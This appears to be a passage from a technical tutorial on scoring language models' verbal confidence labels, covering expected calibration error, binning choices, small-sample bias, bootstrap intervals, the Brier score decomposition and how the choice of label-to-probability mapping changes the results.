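| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

These fitted values may not be plain success rates. If they were, the last row would mean that GPT-4o was never right when it said "likely", which is hard to believe. Every fitted value published for this comparison also matches a multiple of 1/31 to three decimals, with the lowest at exactly 0 and the highest at exactly 1, which suggests that the values are ranks or have been rescaled. They are better evidence about the order of the phrases than about the probability each one represents.

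"I think" has a higher fitted value than "very likely". On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the human values gave GPT-4o an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than chance. The fitted values raised it to around 0.6, which means that the fit changed the order of some answers. The fitted values are therefore better than the human values for picking out doubtful answers.

Fitting a probability to a label assumes that the label will keep the success rate it had in the sample. This requires enough data. Duan and colleagues found that AUROC rose from about 0.52 to 0.60 as they increased the training set from 100 to 500 questions. It also requires new tasks to be similar to those in the sample. In the worked example, 0.738 is an average of 0.95 on easy tasks and 0.40 on hard ones, so it is a poor estimate for either. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that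 the values of confidence phrases were fairly stable within a dataset but changed between datasets. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that the order of the phrases was more stable than the model's internal confidence behind each one.

### Why fitting and scoring need separate data

If the evaluator fits the mapping and computes the ECE on the same answers, the ECE is zero, because each label's stated confidence is its success rate on those answers. This is true of the fitted mapping in the worked example, and it would also be true if a model assigned its labels at random.

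The usual remedy is to fit the label probabilities on one set of questions and score them on another. For VOCAL, Duan and colleagues drew 300 training questions from each dataset and tested on 1,000 others. With less data, researchers can use cross-validation, which splits the questions into, say, five parts and scores each part with probabilities fitted on the other four.

Fitting and scoring on separate data means the ECE is no longer guaranteed to be zero. Suppose the evaluator splits the 1,000 tasks at random into two halves, fits on one and scores on the other. The expected ECE is about 0.04, all of it from chance differences between the halves. A low score shows only that the labels' success rates were stable across the halves, not that "almost certain" is an honest description. The fit changed the label's meaning from 95% to 74%, but a listener who hasn't seen the fitted table will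 still take it to mean 95%.

An evaluator who tries several mappings from labels to probabilities and reports the one with the lowest ECE has also fitted the mapping to the test data, even though each candidate was fixed in advance. Choosing one mapping before looking at the outcomes avoids this.

### A distribution for each label

All the mappings so far give each label a single number, although surveys show that people interpret the same label differently. Wang and colleagues capture this range by representing each label as a probability distribution. They can then distinguish "exactly equal probability" from "maybe", which may both average 50% but differ in how much readers' interpretations vary.

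They use the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the scale from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, α and β. The mean is α/(α + β), and a larger sum α + β makes the curve narrower. To fit it to survey ratings with mean μ and variance σ², they choose the parameters that reproduce both:

α + β = μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1.

If people rated "likely" at 0.70 on average with a standard deviation of 0.10, α + β would be 0.21/0.01 − 1 = 20, which gives α = 14 and β = 6.

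The next step is to divide the confidence scale into bins. An ordinary calculation puts each answer into one bin. Wang and colleagues instead spread it over many bins, with a weight wₙₘ equal to the share of answer n's distribution that lies in bin m. With yₙ as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each bin has a share of the data and a success rate:

pₘ = (1/N) Σ wₙₘ and rₘ = Σ wₙₘ yₙ / Σ wₙₘ, summed over the N answers.

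The bin's mean confidence gₘ is a weighted average calculated in the same way, and the ECE is the sum of pₘ |rₘ − gₘ| over all bins. If every distribution is a single point, this is the ordinary ECE.

The 80 easy tasks labeled "likely" in the worked example show what spreading does. The model succeeded on 60 of them, a rate of 0.75. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that readings of "likely" are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.0 instead of following a beta curve. Their mean is 0.75, and each bin 0.1 wide receives a fifth of the tasks and a fifth of the successes:

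| Bin | Tasks (by weight) | Successes (by weight) | Success rate | Mean confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 16 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 16 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 16 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 16 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 16 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

The distributional ECE for these tasks is 0.12, but it would be zero if "likely" had a single value of 0.75. The model was right 75% of the time, as the average reader expected, but readers who took "likely" to mean 55% or 95% were off by 20 points, and the distributional ECE includes their error. Including it makes sense if the question is whether readers would be misled. However, a vague phrase can then have a high ECE no matter how well the model uses it, so an ECE from distributions isn't comparable with one from single values.

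Spreading answers across bins makes the result depend less on the number of bins. With 100 bins, the number Wang and colleagues use, the same example gives 0.125, almost the same as with ten. Spreading also smooths the curve in the reliability diagram, because neighbouring bins share many of the same answers. When the readings of two labels overlap, their answers also share bins, so underconfidence in one label can partly cancel overconfidence in the other.

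Wang and colleagues compared distributions fitted to the 123-person survey with distributions that GPT-4o wrote for its own list of 12 phrases. GPT-4o's ECE on SciQ was 0.20 with the survey's phrases and 0.11 with its own. They conclude that a model does better with phrases it has defined, but the comparison changed both the phrases and the probabilities attached to them, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. And if a reader understands a phrase differently from GPT-4o, the phrase can still mislead that reader even when ECE is low under GPT-4o's definition.

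### Mapping whole sentences

Each of these methods assigns values to individual labels or phrases. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* that readers respond to a whole statement, in which several cues may interact. The human ratings compiled by Duan and colleagues contain a small example. "No doubt" is rated 0.87 and "sure" 0.83, which average to 0.85, but "I have no doubt, I mean I'm sure it's" is rated 0.81, lower than either phrase alone.

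Yeh and colleagues fit a beta distribution to readers' confidence in the complete statement. The distribution's mean is the typical reading, and α + β measures how strongly readers agree. These readers are language models, so their ratings may agree more closely than human ratings would, and any tendency of models to assign phrases too high a probability would carry over into the fitted distribution.

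*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* trains a small language model, DistilRoBERTa, to predict the confidence people would assign to a hedged sentence. To build the dataset, the researchers had four large models write 40,000 hedged answers at five levels of confidence. They then sampled 10,000 of these answers and paid online workers for five ratings of each on a scale from 0 to 100.

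The trained mapper had a mean squared error of 50.7 against the average human rating, or a typical error of about 7 points. GPT-5, prompted to rate the same sentences directly, had a mean squared error of 183.2, or about 14 points. A version of the mapper trained without human ratings, on evenly spaced values for the five levels, had a typical error of about 9 points. The mapper also takes far less compute to run than a large model.

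Errors in everyday use are probably larger than these. Only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings survived filtering, mainly because the researchers discarded any rating more than one standard deviation from the mean for its level. This removed careless workers, but also people who sincerely read a phrase differently. The human-rated training sentences came from the same filtered pool, which gives the mapper an advantage over GPT-5 on the test. Only 64 of the 1,622 test sentences were written at high confidence, although models express high confidence most of the time. The mapper is trained on readers' ratings, without data on whether answers were correct, so it estimates only what listeners take a phrase to mean. Its output still has to be compared with the success rate.

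## Computing expected calibration error from labels

Once every label has a probability, the expected calibration error (ECE) takes one line of arithmetic per label. For N answers and K labels,

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |aₖ − cₖ|, summed over k = 1, …, K.

Here nₖ is the number of answers with label k, aₖ is their success rate, and cₖ is the probability that the mapping assigns to the label. Because the formula takes the absolute value of the difference, overconfidence and underconfidence both count as error. The factor nₖ/N is the fraction of answers with label k. A label that is off by 0.30 adds 0.15 to the ECE if the model uses it for half of its answers, but only 0.003 if the model uses it for one in a hundred.

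Under the convention mapping, the worked example gives:

| Label | Share of use | Success rate | Stated confidence | Difference | Share × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.65 | 0.738 | 0.95 | 0.212 | 0.1375 |
| Likely | 0.23 | 0.457 | 0.75 | 0.293 | 0.0675 |
| Unsure | 0.12 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.0300 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.615 | 0.85 | | 0.2350 |

The ECE over all 1,000 tasks is 0.235, and counting successes gives the same answer. If "almost certain" meant 95%, 617.5 of the 650 tasks with that label would have succeeded, but 480 did, which is 137.5 too few. The other two labels fall short by 67.5 and 30 successes, so the total shortfall is 235 in 1,000 tasks, or 0.235.

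"Almost certain" has the smallest difference of the three labels but contributes more than half of the ECE, because the model uses it so often. Some evaluators therefore also report the maximum calibration error, the largest difference for any one label, which is 0.293 here. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) does this for five ordered confidence levels, with one bin per level. When models filled gaps in proofs, Claude Opus 4.5 had an error of 0.05 at the top level but 0.22 at its worst level. GPT-5.2's error at the top level was 0.008. For a user who accepts only the answers with the highest confidence, the error at the top level matters most, and it appears in a table like the one above but not in the ECE alone.

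### Numbers need bins

The general definition of ECE is the expected value of |Pr(Z = 1 | C) − C|, where C is stated confidence and Z is 1 for a correct answer. Wang and colleagues use this definition in their study of reinforcement learning. With labels, many answers share each value of C, so the evaluator can count successes at each value. If a model can state any probability between 0 and 1, few answers may share a value, so the evaluator groups nearby values into bins and compares each bin's success rate with its mean stated confidence.

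The choice of bins can change the result considerably. Pavlovic works through nine classifications of inputs as cat, dog or toad, six of them correct, and gets an ECE of 0.104 with five equal bins. Other groupings of the same nine predictions give:

| Grouping | ECE |
|---|---|
| One bin | 0.049 |
| Five equal bins | 0.104 |
| Ten equal bins, upper edge included | 0.176 |
| Ten equal bins, lower edge included | 0.236 |
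| Each prediction in its own bin | 0.409 |

The two results for ten bins differ only because one prediction has a confidence of exactly 0.70, which can go in the bin below or the bin above. Nine predictions are far too few for a real evaluation, but this choice also matters in large samples when models often state round numbers such as 90%, which falls exactly on an edge.

Papers don't always make clear which bin a value on a boundary belongs to. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ten equal bins and an eleventh for a confidence of exactly 1.0. Its formula puts 0.90 in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, but its description in words suggests the next bin up. Neither this formula nor the one in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) has a bin for a confidence of exactly 0, so code that followed either one literally would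 drop every answer with a stated confidence of 0%.

*Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured how the number of bins affects the ECE of GPT-5.2's stated confidence on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Most of the stated values were one of a few numbers, such as 90, 95 and 100. The ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that the number of bins mattered less on a multilingual version of the test, using confidence taken from the models' layers instead of a stated number. With 10 to 25 bins, the ECE for languages other than English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% for LLaMA-3 and between 26.8% and 28.3% for Aya.

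Bins can hold equal numbers of answers instead of having equal widths. ECEsweep, which *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses for language models, does this and also chooses the number of bins from the data. It adds bins as long as the success rate still rises from each bin to the next. But equal-sized bins work poorly when many replies state the same confidence. If more than half of a model's replies are exactly 95%, they can't all fit into one of ten such bins, so identical replies end up in different bins.

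*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports a ten-bin ECE and a smoothed version, smECE, that has no bin edges. When stated numbers cluster heavily on a few values, it is also reasonable to treat each distinct number as a label with its own bin. This removes the edges but leaves some bins with very few answers.

### Merging labels can only lower the score or leave it unchanged

Merging two labels can lower the ECE but can't raise it. Suppose the labels are used n₁ and n₂ times, and their stated confidence exceeds their success rate by d₁ and d₂. They contribute (n₁|d₁| + n₂|d₂|)/N to the ECE before the merger and |n₁d₁ + n₂d₂|/N after it. The two contributions are equal if both labels err in the same direction, and the second is smaller if one label is overconfident and the other underconfident.

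Coarse bins can make a model look better calibrated than it is, because overconfidence in some labels cancels underconfidence in others. The GPT-4.1 placement decisions described earlier had an ECE of 0.152, but putting them all in one bin would give 0.013, the size of their signed gap. In the worked example, all three labels are overconfident, so putting all 1,000 tasks in one bin still gives 0.235. Merging bins cannot raise the ECE if the merged bin's confidence is the average over its answers, but it can if the evaluator gives the merged label a new value, such as the midpoint of a range.

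Splitting has the opposite effect and can raise ECE substantially. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two equally common cases, one always positive and the other always negative. A model that states 0.5 for both has an ECE of zero. If it states 0.49 for the negative case and 0.51 for the positive one, the success rate is 0 at the first value and 1 at the second. The ECE rises to 0.49, even though each stated number changed by only 0.01 and the model now separates the two cases perfectly.

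Synonyms can cause a similar problem. In the survey of 123 readers, "likely" and "probably" both had a median of 70%. An evaluator who groups answers by stated confidence, as the general definition requires, puts both words in one bin. An evaluator who groups by label uses two bins and may get a higher ECE. If the median for "probably" were 71% in a later survey, the first evaluator would also need two bins, and the ECE could jump. Chidambaram and colleagues found that such jumps hardly matter for standard image classifiers, where ordinary binned ECE and a smoothed version gave nearly identical results. Those classifiers produce finely graded probabilities, so the finding may not extend to verbal labels. It's safer to report whether synonyms shared a bin.

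### Absolute, squared and root-mean-square error

Papers also use the name ECE for versions that square the differences. The squared version is

Σ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − cₖ)²,

and its square root is the root-mean-square version. For the worked example, the absolute version is 0.235, the squared version 0.056 and the root-mean-square version 0.237. Someone who took the 0.056 for an ordinary ECE would think the model four times better calibrated than it is.

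The root-mean-square version is never smaller than the absolute one, because squaring gives large differences more weight. The two are close here because the three labels are off by similar amounts. If one rarely used label were badly wrong and the others nearly right, the two versions would differ more. The absolute version is easier to explain, as the average difference between stated confidence and actual success rate. Statisticians often prefer the squared version because its bias in small samples has a simple formula.

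### Why small samples inflate the error

Even when a label is perfectly calibrated, its success rate in a finite sample rarely equals its stated confidence. In 50 flips of a fair coin, for example, the share of heads is usually a few percentage points away from one half. These chance differences average out in the signed gap because some are positive and others negative. ECE uses their absolute values, so each difference adds to the measured error.

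For a label with a true success rate of p that a model uses n times, the observed success rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). On a normal curve, the average absolute deviation is √(2/π) times the standard deviation, so a perfectly calibrated label shows an average error of about

√(2p(1 − p)/(πn)).

When a label is used n = 50 times, sampling error makes its observed accuracy differ from its true accuracy p by an average of 0.025 at p = 0.95 and 0.056 at p = 0.5. Using the label four times as often halves this average difference.

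Weighting these errors by each label's share of use gives the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance. This chance ECE is about 0.014 for the label counts in the worked example under the convention mapping. With 100 tasks and the same mix of labels, it would be about 0.044, so an ECE of 0.04 on 100 tasks is no evidence of miscalibration. The chance ECE also rises with the number of labels, in proportion to its square root if the model uses all labels equally often and p(1 − p) is similar for each.

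The inflation shrinks when a label is clearly miscalibrated. The success rate of "almost certain" is 0.212 below its stated confidence, with a standard deviation of 0.017. Chance might make the difference 0.19 or 0.23, but it won't reverse the sign, so overestimates and underestimates of the gap nearly cancel on average. The ECE of 0.235 therefore has almost none of this bias, which mainly affects models that are close to calibrated.

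The bias also depends on accuracy. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) studied this in 180 image classifiers in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They distinguished a binning bias, which always lowers the estimated ECE, from a sampling bias, which always raises it. The sampling bias is largest for accuracies near 0.5, where p(1 − p) peaks, and it grows with the number of bins. In one family of classifiers, after a standard recalibration, ECE rose almost linearly with the share of images classified wrongly when there were many bins and fell almost linearly when there were few. Less accurate models therefore looked worse calibrated with many bins and better calibrated with few.

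Minderer and colleagues derived the bias exactly for the squared version. When each label has its own bin, stated confidence doesn't vary within a bin, and their result simplifies to

bias = (1/N) Σ aₖ(1 − aₖ),

where aₖ is now the label's true success rate. A label that succeeds 95% of the time adds 0.0475/N and one that succeeds 40% of the time adds 0.24/N, about five times as much. This matters when an evaluator compares easy and hard tasks, since part of a difference in ECE can come from the success rates alone.

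### Corrections and intervals

An estimator that removes this bias predates the image study. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) analysed its accuracy for models with a finite set of outputs, which is also the situation with labels. For each label, the estimator replaces the squared difference with

(aₖ − cₖ)² − aₖ(1 − aₖ)/(nₖ − 1).

The subtracted term estimates how much of the squared difference comes from chance. With B bins, the sample size needed to reach a given relative accuracy is proportional to √B with the correction and to B without it. The reduction in sample size is small for three labels and large for a model that expresses confidence with dozens of distinct numbers.

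In the worked example, the correction reduces the root-mean-square error only from 0.237 to 0.236. It matters more in small samples. Suppose a model uses a label with a stated confidence of 0.50 on 50 tasks and succeeds on 27. The squared difference is 0.0016, and subtracting the correction of 0.0051 gives −0.0035. A negative value means that the difference is smaller than chance alone would typically produce.

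The absolute version has no equally simple correction, but an evaluator can estimate its chance level by simulation. Each simulated run marks every answer correct with its stated probability and incorrect otherwise, then computes the ECE. Several thousand runs give the range of ECE values to expect from perfectly calibrated labels. An observed ECE above nearly all of these values is strong evidence of miscalibration.

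Many papers use a bootstrap interval to show the uncertainty in the ECE. The bootstrap draws N answers from the sample with replacement, recalculates the ECE, and repeats this many times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. For the worked example, it would run from about 0.21 to 0.26. If the model answered each question several times, the bootstrap should draw whole questions with all their answers, because answers to the same question aren't independent.

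The bootstrap is unreliable when the ECE is small. It treats chance differences in the sample as real and adds more by resampling, so the interval can be too high and miss a true value near zero. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations with 100 cases in which the bootstrap's 90% intervals contained the true error much less than 90% of the time for models with little miscalibration. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap interval ran from 2.97% to 11.30%, which suggests miscalibration. The paper's method, which starts from a corrected estimator of the squared error, gave an interval from 0 to 8.27%.

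Sun and colleagues also tested stated confidence from four language models on the 100 business-ethics questions in MMLU:

| Model | ECE with 20 bins | Significantly miscalibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 37.26% | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 13.92% | No |
| Qwen-3-8B | 9.02% | No |
| Qwen-3-14B | 7.20% | No |

With only 100 questions, an ECE as high as 13.92% could arise by chance even if the labels are well calibrated. A test on so few questions can also easily miss substantial miscalibration, so a non-significant result doesn't show that the labels are calibrated.

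The theory behind their interval assumes that confidence is spread over the whole scale and that no bin holds a large share of the answers. Labels violate both assumptions, and in the worked example one label accounts for 65% of the answers. An ordinary 95% interval for each label's success rate avoids the problem. In the example, these intervals are about 0.70 to 0.77 for "almost certain", 0.39 to 0.52 for "likely" and 0.17 to 0.33 for "unsure". Each interval excludes the probability that the convention mapping gives its label, so chance does not plausibly explain any label's overconfidence.

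No interval can correct for test questions that the model saw in training. Sun and colleagues mixed memorized training images into an image classifier's test set. The estimated calibration error fell as the share of training images rose, and it was close to zero when the set contained only training images. A language model that has memorized a benchmark could look well calibrated for the same reason.

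### The Brier score and its parts

ECE measures only calibration, while the Brier score also takes discrimination into account. It is the average squared difference between stated confidence and outcome,

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cⱼ − zⱼ)², summed over the N answers,

where cⱼ is the stated confidence of answer j and zⱼ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A correct answer at 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.9025.

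When each stated confidence has its own bin, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the squared version of ECE, so despite its name a lower value is better. Resolution is the measure introduced earlier, the spread of the labels' success rates around the overall rate ā. Uncertainty is ā(1 − ā), which depends only on how often the model succeeds. For the worked example under the convention mapping, the main measures are:

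| Measure | Value | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | +0.235 | Direction and size of the average error |
| ECE | 0.235 | Average error per answer, ignoring direction |
| Brier score | 0.262 | Calibration, discrimination and difficulty together |
| Reliability | 0.056 | Loss from miscalibration |
| Resolution | 0.032 | Gain from separating better tasks from worse ones |
| Uncertainty | 0.237 | Score of a constant forecaster at 0.615 |
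| AUROC | 0.68 | Ranking of successes above failures |

The Brier score of 0.262 is worse than the 0.237 that the model would get by stating 0.615 every time. The labels carry information, but taken at face value, their miscalibration adds more to the score (0.056) than their resolution subtracts (0.032). Without the miscalibration, the score would be 0.205. The ECE or the AUROC alone would not show that the miscalibration outweighs the resolution.

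Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, go further and argue that calibration measures should play no part in judging how good a system's probabilities are. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If one system has a lower ECE and another has higher accuracy, these measures don't show which system gives the better probabilities, whereas a proper scoring rule ranks them directly. Ferrer and Ramos would use calibration measures only during development, to decide whether a system needs recalibration. They prefer to normalize the score to make it easier to interpret. Dividing the worked example's score by that of the constant forecaster gives 1.10, and any value above 1 means that the stated probabilities score worse than always stating the overall success rate.

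Their argument is convincing for choosing between systems. But the Brier score alone doesn't explain a bad result, which could come from misleading words, uninformative labels or a success rate near one half. A model that mostly fails can also get a good Brier score. *Beyond the Final Layer* found that ECE and the Brier score disagreed for a model that could barely do the task in Chinese. Its confidence was uniformly low and its answers were mostly wrong, so its Brier score was good, but the ECE still reflected the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. The study advises against interpreting calibration measures when accuracy is at or below chance. Reporting the three parts of the Brier score next to the ECE makes such cases easier to recognize.

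### Low ECE with low resolution

The audit of Qwen2.5 models by Ghosh and colleagues shows how much these measures can disagree on real data. Besides labels and agreement among ten sampled answers, it included a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state before the model answers. All three signals were available for 842 questions:

| Signal | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
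|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence labels | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.1713 |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.1524 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.1465 |

The labels have the best ECE and sampling agreement the worst, but the Brier score reverses the order. Choosing by ECE alone would therefore select the least informative of the three signals. Sampling agreement is about 0.006 worse than the labels on reliability but 0.032 better on resolution. Always predicting the 28% success rate would give a Brier score of 0.202. The labels improve on that by 0.031 and sampling agreement by 0.056.

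The labels' lead over the probe also depends on the number of bins, falling from 0.013 with 15 bins to 0.001 with 10. In a larger comparison, where each signal covered a different set of questions, the ECEs were 0.036 for labels, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for sampling agreement. The 95% bootstrap interval for the difference between best and worst ran from −0.016 to 0.027, so the data don't establish any ranking by ECE. Each signal's own interval extended at least about twice as far above the estimate as below it, which is consistent with the bootstrap's upward bias.

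The labels' low ECE doesn't mean that the models used the words honestly, because Ghosh and colleagues appear to have recalibrated the labels separately for each combination of model and question set before scoring them. This moves stated confidence towards the model's success rate on that question set, whichever words the model used. It can also add resolution, because the same label gets a lower probability on a question set where the model often fails. After recalibration, the correlation between labels and probe rose from 0.086 to 0.83, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute mostly to differences in difficulty. Some of the labels' resolution of 0.032 may therefore reflect which question set an answer came from rather than which answers the model had reason to doubt.

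## Testing how much the result depends on the mapping

The ECE of 0.235 in the worked example depends on the convention mapping as well as on the model. Other mappings give very different results for the same 1,000 answers and the same labels:

| Mapping | Almost certain | Likely | Unsure | ECE | Signed gap | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.235 | +0.235 | 0.262 | 0.68 |
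| Thirds | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.082 | +0.062 | 0.212 | 0.68 |
| Fitted, in sample | 0.738 | 0.457 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.205 | 0.68 |

The fitted mapping gives an ECE of zero because it uses the same tasks for fitting and scoring. The thirds mapping uses no outcomes, yet it cuts the ECE by about two thirds. It does well because the model's success rates of 0.74, 0.46 and 0.25 happen to be spread fairly evenly over the scale.

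The mapping can also change whether a label counts as overconfident or underconfident. "Unsure" is overconfident by 0.25 under the convention mapping and underconfident by 0.083 under the thirds mapping. The thirds mapping also reverses the comparison with a constant forecaster, whose Brier score is 0.237, so that the model scores better. Only the AUROC stays the same, because all three mappings keep the labels in the same order.

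### How far a new mapping can move the ECE

There is a simple limit on the effect of changing the mapping. Let wₖ = nₖ/N be the share of answers with label k, and suppose the label's value changes from cₖ to c′ₖ. The distance from the success rate aₖ to the new value can't exceed the distance to the old value plus the distance between the two values. The same is true with the old and new values exchanged, so the label's error changes by at most |c′ₖ − cₖ|. Weighting by use and adding up the labels gives

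|ECE(c′) − ECE(c)| ≤ Σ wₖ |c′ₖ − cₖ|.

The right-hand side is the average change in stated confidence per answer. For a switch from the convention mapping to the thirds mapping, it is 0.173:

| Label | Share of use | Change in value | Share × change in value | Fall in the label's contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.65 | 0.117 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Likely | 0.23 | 0.250 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
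| Unsure | 0.12 | 0.333 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| All | 1.00 | | 0.173 | 0.153 |

The actual change is 0.153. The values of "almost certain" and "likely" move towards their success rates without passing them, so their errors fall by as much as the values move. "Unsure" drops from 0.50 to 0.167, passing its success rate of 0.25. Its value moves by 0.333, but its error shrinks only from 0.250 to 0.083, which accounts for the missing 0.020.

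The limit doesn't depend on which answers are correct, so an evaluator can compute it as soon as the model has labeled the tasks, before grading any answers. The choice between two plausible mappings hardly matters if they differ by 0.02 per answer, but it could decide the result if they differ by 0.17.

When two models both switch to the new mapping, the difference between their ECEs can change by at most the sum of their limits. If the difference is larger than that sum, the model with the lower ECE will stay ahead. The limits hold only if each label keeps its own bin, because merging labels can lower the ECE by more than the limit.

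### Survey values and fitted values for the same labels

Tian and colleagues made this comparison in 2023, with chat models that newer ones have since replaced. The models labeled their answers to 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ and 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The researchers calculated one set of scores with values from the 123-person survey and another with each label's success rate, fitted by five-fold cross-validation.

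| Model | TriviaQA: survey | TriviaQA: fitted | SciQ: survey | SciQ: fitted | TruthfulQA: survey | TruthfulQA: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.051 | 0.056 | 0.148 | 0.028 | 0.241 | 0.082 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.062 | 0.058 | 0.166 | 0.064 | 0.306 | 0.125 |
| Claude 1 | 0.053 | 0.074 | 0.253 | 0.089 | 0.443 | 0.139 |
| Claude 2 | 0.085 | 0.060 | 0.238 | 0.049 | 0.381 | 0.099 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.071 | 0.019 | 0.376 | 0.047 |

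For GPT-4, the mapping makes almost no difference on TriviaQA, but the survey values give an ECE five times as high as the fitted values on SciQ and three times as high on TruthfulQA. Fitting lowered the ECE in 13 of the 15 comparisons. The two increases, for GPT-4 and Claude 1 on TriviaQA, are small enough that they could be sampling error. Each scored part of TriviaQA had 200 questions, so even a single, perfectly calibrated label with a success rate of 0.9 would have an ECE of about 0.017 by chance.

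The ranking of the models also depends on the mapping, even though their answers and labels stay the same. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4 is the best calibrated of the five models with survey values, and Llama-2 is third. With fitted values, Llama-2 is first and GPT-3.5 drops from second to fourth. On TriviaQA, Claude 1 drops from second to fourth with fitted values.

Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average "(squared)" error, so it isn't clear whether they used the absolute or the squared version. The comparisons between mappings hold for either. If they used the absolute version, the limit derived above implies that Llama-2's fitted values on TruthfulQA differed from the survey values by roughly 0.329 or more, averaged over its answers, because its ECE changed by that much. This difference measures how far Llama-2's use of the labels was from ordinary usage.

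The study doesn't report success rates for the three question sets, so readers can't compute the signed gap to confirm that the errors under the survey values were overconfidence. They also can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of how often each model failed.

Another published measure gives rough limits on the success rates. Tian and colleagues report the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, the share of answers accepted when the most confident are taken first. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, accuracy is the same at every coverage and the area equals the success rate a. If every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, the area is a(1 − ln a). Setting this expression equal to the reported area and solving for a gives the lowest possible success rate. The highest is the reported area itself, provided that the model's confidence is no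 worse than random.

| Question set | Area for GPT-4, survey values | Possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.931 | 0.65–0.93 |
| SciQ | 0.835 | 0.48–0.84 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.651 | 0.29–0.65 |

GPT-4 therefore got at most about two thirds of the TruthfulQA questions right, and possibly less than a third. Results from later models suggest a success rate in the lower half of that range. Wang and colleagues, who represented each label as a distribution, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on SciQ and TruthfulQA. Using labels, these models got 66–73% of SciQ right but only 31–39% of TruthfulQA. The 2023 study used different models and grading, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

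The area depends on the order of the labels and should stay the same if fitting preserves that order. On TruthfulQA, it changed little for GPT-4, from 0.651 to 0.632, but fell from 0.530 to 0.446 for Claude 2. Fitting probably put some rare labels in the wrong order. A label kept its survey value only if the model never used it in the fitting data, so a label used once received 0 or 1. Llama-2's area rose on both TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, which suggests that the survey order didn't suit that model.

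### Ten labels with printed ranges

In a newer experiment, the prompt defined what each label meant. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, four models answered 1,000 four-option factual questions, then rated their answers with the ten labels described earlier. The researchers scored each label at the midpoint of its range. As a check, they also refitted the values on a separate 1,000 questions using isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting values that never decrease from one label to the next higher one. They compared the labels with the models' token probabilities, before and after rescaling with one fitted parameter.

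| Model | ECE: labels, midpoints | ECE: labels, refitted | ECE: token probabilities, raw | ECE: token probabilities, rescaled | AUROC: labels | AUROC: token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.388 | 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.257 | 0.037 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.242 | 0.107 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.290 | 0.079 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

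The supplementary text gives a range of 0.005 to 0.032 for the refitted labels, but its table lists 0.001 for GPT-4o. That value is partly luck, because GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right, and at that success rate a single constant fitted on one set of 1,000 questions would typically miss the success rate on another set by about 0.017.

Refitting the mapping between midpoints and accuracy removes nearly all of the error, and in that sense the researchers are right that the poor raw scores come from the mapping and not from a basic limitation of the labels. But the midpoints weren't arbitrary, because the models saw the ranges before they chose a label. Any value inside a printed range is at most 0.05 from its midpoint, so no mapping that respects the ranges can change the ECE by more than 0.05. GPT-4o's ECE would still be at least 0.216, and DeepSeek's, the lowest of the four, at least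 0.109, so the models didn't use the scale as the prompt defined it.

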